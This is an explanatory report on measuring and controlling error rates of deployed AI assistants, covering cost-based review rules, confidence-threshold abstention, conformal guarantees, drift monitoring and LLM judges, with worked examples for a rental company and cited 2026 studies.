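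T-Tech's assistant is one of the few whose free-text answers experts have graded in real use. It answers questions about bonuses for referring friends, and it can ask the customer for details or hand the conversation to a person. The company set a limit of 5% for critical errors. Assessors who didn't know which system they were grading found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 randomly chosen conversation segments (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), which would also meet a 2% limit. In a randomized test, the share of conversations closed without a person rose from 63.3% with the old scripted bot to 80.8% with the assistant.

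An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. This removes individual false alarms, but it also removes real errors that only one or two people noticed.

Less serious errors were much more common. In reviews from 19 of the first 25 days of monitoring after launch, 12.1% of 13,615 consultations had an error of some kind. The cost rule has to include these errors too. If critical errors cost 1,000 euros and the others 100, the error rates from the two reviews give an average cost of $0.007 \times 1000 + 0.114 \times 100 = 18.4$ euros per answer, just below the cost of a check.

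T-Tech's offline benchmark would have been a poor substitute for this review. It contained only requests that the old bot had passed to a person, and an LLM judge flagged 8.6% of the assistant's text answers. In live use, assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6%. The two rates were measured with different definitions and graders, so one can't be used to predict the other. Another version of the assistant matched the style of staff replies better in offline tests but closed a smaller share of conversations without a person (78.6% against 84.4%).

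### Selective answering

Even if a class of question fails the test as a whole, some of its answers may be safe to send. In selective answering, the assistant replies only when its confidence score is above a threshold, and a person handles the rest. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. The score can come from token probabilities, the assistant's stated confidence or agreement among sampled answers. It doesn't have to be calibrated, as long as answers with higher scores are wrong less often.

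Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 high-confidence answers, of which 0.5% are wrong; 200 medium-confidence answers, of which 4% are wrong; and 200 low-confidence answers, of which 15% are wrong. Staff check every answer that doesn't go out directly.

| Sent unchecked | Coverage | Error rate among these | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
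| None | 0% | – | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| High confidence | 60% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| High and medium | 80% | 1.4% | 11,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| All | 100% | 4.1% | 41,000 | 0 | 41,000 |

At 80% coverage, the average error rate is still below 2%, but the company pays 4,000 euros more than at 60%. The medium-confidence answers cost 40 euros each if unchecked and 20 euros if checked, so staff should check them. The cost rule applies to each group separately, not to the average over everything the assistant sends. Many published methods maximize coverage while keeping the average error rate below a target, which costs more in this example.

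Dong and Shinnou (2026) study one such method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They tested seven open models on TriviaQA, whose questions call for free-text answers, using semantic entropy over ten samples as the signal. Qwen2.5 14B was wrong on 8.8% of all questions. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered 62% of them and was wrong on 4.0% of those answers. For the weaker Vicuna 7B, the method found no usable threshold in 99 of 100 random splits of the data.

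These models are old and small, but the grading is a bigger concern. An answer counted as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. A reply with the wrong date could pass, so the measured 4.0% may be too low.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs. Chatrath and colleagues had 16 systems answer 750 audit questions about patient records by choosing one of four verdicts. On the cases used to set the review thresholds, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. The researchers assumed that human reviewers are right 90% of the time. To reach a combined reliability of 76%, people would then have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's, whose stated confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. At a target of 85%, people would have to review more than 90% of every system's verdicts.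 With such reviewers, no threshold could reach the rental company's 98%.

Some questions can't be answered from the contract, and answering one confidently is also an error. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna legal questions with the correct option removed. The model still picked an option in 60% of cases, and its stated confidence in these wrong picks averaged 0.91. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) addresses this problem by setting two thresholds, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is right.

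The assistant should hand difficult questions to a person early. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that when a person took over a question beyond the AI's abilities, customer ratings were about the same as in chats that people handled throughout. When the person took over after the customer had become frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower.

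### Choosing a threshold and conformal guarantees

A company that tries many thresholds on one sample may pick one that looks safe only by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example. An earlier method, which picks the highest-coverage threshold the sample allows, exceeds its target error rate even though the sample and the future cases come from the same distribution.

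Dong and Shinnou's proof avoids the problem by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among the thresholds. With ten thresholds fixed in advance, each gets 0.5% and needs about 265 error-free answers. They skipped this division in their experiments, so the proof doesn't fully cover their results.

Chatrath and colleagues instead chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming 5 points above the target, and tested it unchanged on the other half. Across the range of targets, 95% of the thresholds passed this test, compared with 46% without the margin. The rental company could do the same by choosing a threshold on one sample and then grading 150 new answers that score above it. If 60% of answers score above the threshold, this would take about 250 new questions.

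Conformal methods also provide guarantees without requiring calibrated confidence. They assume exchangeability, which means that the test cases and future cases were equally likely to come in any order. In their basic form, they return a set of answers. For example, a developer can score how unlikely the model found the right answer to each of 99 test questions. The right answer to a new question is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among these scores, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. If the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the 95th lowest test score, the set will include the right one at least 95% of the time.

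A customer can't do much with a set of two deadlines. The company could reply only when the set contains a single answer, but the 95% figure doesn't apply to those replies alone. If half of the sets contain one answer, and the 5% of sets that lack the correct answer are all in that half, 10% of the replies will be wrong.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on small models that choose from fixed options, after changes such as new topics or different option lists. With a target error rate of 10%, answering only when the set contained a single answer exceeded the target in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, depending on the model. Thresholds based directly on the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 3 to 5 tests when the confidence score combined several signs of uncertainty, but in 5 to 15 when the score was just the probability of the model's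 top option. With a 5% target, several of the methods accepted almost nothing because the samples were too small to support such a strict limit.

A guarantee also applies only to the outcome that testers measured. Zollo and colleagues proved that their method's confidence approaches the rate at which a model's answers agree with one another, but the proof doesn't cover whether the answers are right.

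### New contracts, monitoring and retesting

If the company starts to offer leases with an option to buy, the old result doesn't apply to questions about them, because those questions are not interchangeable with the ones in its sample. If answers about these leases make up 10% of the unchecked answers, all of that 10% could be wrong, and the upper bound on the overall error rate rises from 2% to $0.9 \times 2\% + 10\% = 11.8\%$. Staff should check every answer about these leases until the assistant passes a separate test on them. A change in the mix of the old classes is less serious, because each class has already passed on its own.

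The error rate can also rise without any obvious change, so staff should keep grading a random sample of the unchecked answers. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 answers a month and staff grade 50 of them, at a cost of 1,000 euros. They investigate if they find at least two errors. With an error rate of 0.5%, this rule causes a false alarm in 2.6% of months. If the rate jumps to 5%, they have a 72% chance of noticing in the first month. By then the assistant will have sent about 50 wrong answers, costing 50,000 euros, so a larger sample may be worth paying for.

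Some warning signs require no grading, and the company can use them to decide when to grade more answers. It can track how often each class of question comes up, how many questions the assistant passes to staff and how many customers ask again within two days. Saeed and colleagues compared how often a model chose each option in groups of 50 cases with its earlier rates. This test detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of right answers, while tests based on confidence or embeddings missed them.

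What the company has to repeat depends on what changed. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three situations, which in this case would look like this:

| Change | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Costs or targets | A check now costs 10 euros, so the limit is 1% | Recalculate from the existing grades; 150 faultless answers are no longer enough |
| The standard for a right answer | A new law shortens notice periods | Regrade the saved answers, and run again any that lack the necessary records |
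| The assistant or its questions | A new model version, search tool or contract type | Run the assistant again and repeat the test |

If staff change the threshold or the instructions after seeing the test results, they need new questions for the next test.

### When a check costs as much as the work

A specialist may have to read a whole contract to check one answer, which takes as long as answering the question herself. In that case, a checked answer saves no time, and a wrong draft may mislead her, as wrong AI advice misled people in the experiments on film questions, so the assistant is useful only for answers she can rely on without checking. In the clinical audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the 76% target only when people reviewed every verdict, so it would have saved no review work.

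The company can try to make checks cheaper by having the assistant quote the clause behind each answer, which might cut the cost of a specialist's check from 20 euros to 5. But the specialist could miss an amendment elsewhere that overrides the quoted clause, so the company should measure how many errors the quick check misses. The cheaper check also lowers the highest acceptable error rate for unchecked answers to 0.5%, and it takes 600 answers without an error to support the claim that the assistant meets that limit.

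A second model is another inexpensive way to check an answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes an LLM judge that first grades an answer from its own knowledge. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and grades the answer again, and if its confidence is still too low, it flags the answer for a person. The rental company's judge could search the contract instead of the web. However, the method limits the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong, not the share of wrong answers among those it passes. If 4% of the assistant's answers are wrong, a judge that passes everything gives a wrong verdict only 4% of the time but catches no errors. The company would still have to grade a sample of the answers the judge passed.

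Making errors less costly may be easier. If the company promises to honor any cancellation date its assistant gives, a wrong date might cost it 200 euros in lost rent instead of 1,000 in refunds and lost business. With a 20-euro check, the acceptable error rate rises to 10%, and 30 faultless answers are enough to support the claim that the assistant stays within it. For questions where neither checks nor errors can be made cheap enough, staff should write the answers without a draft from the assistant.
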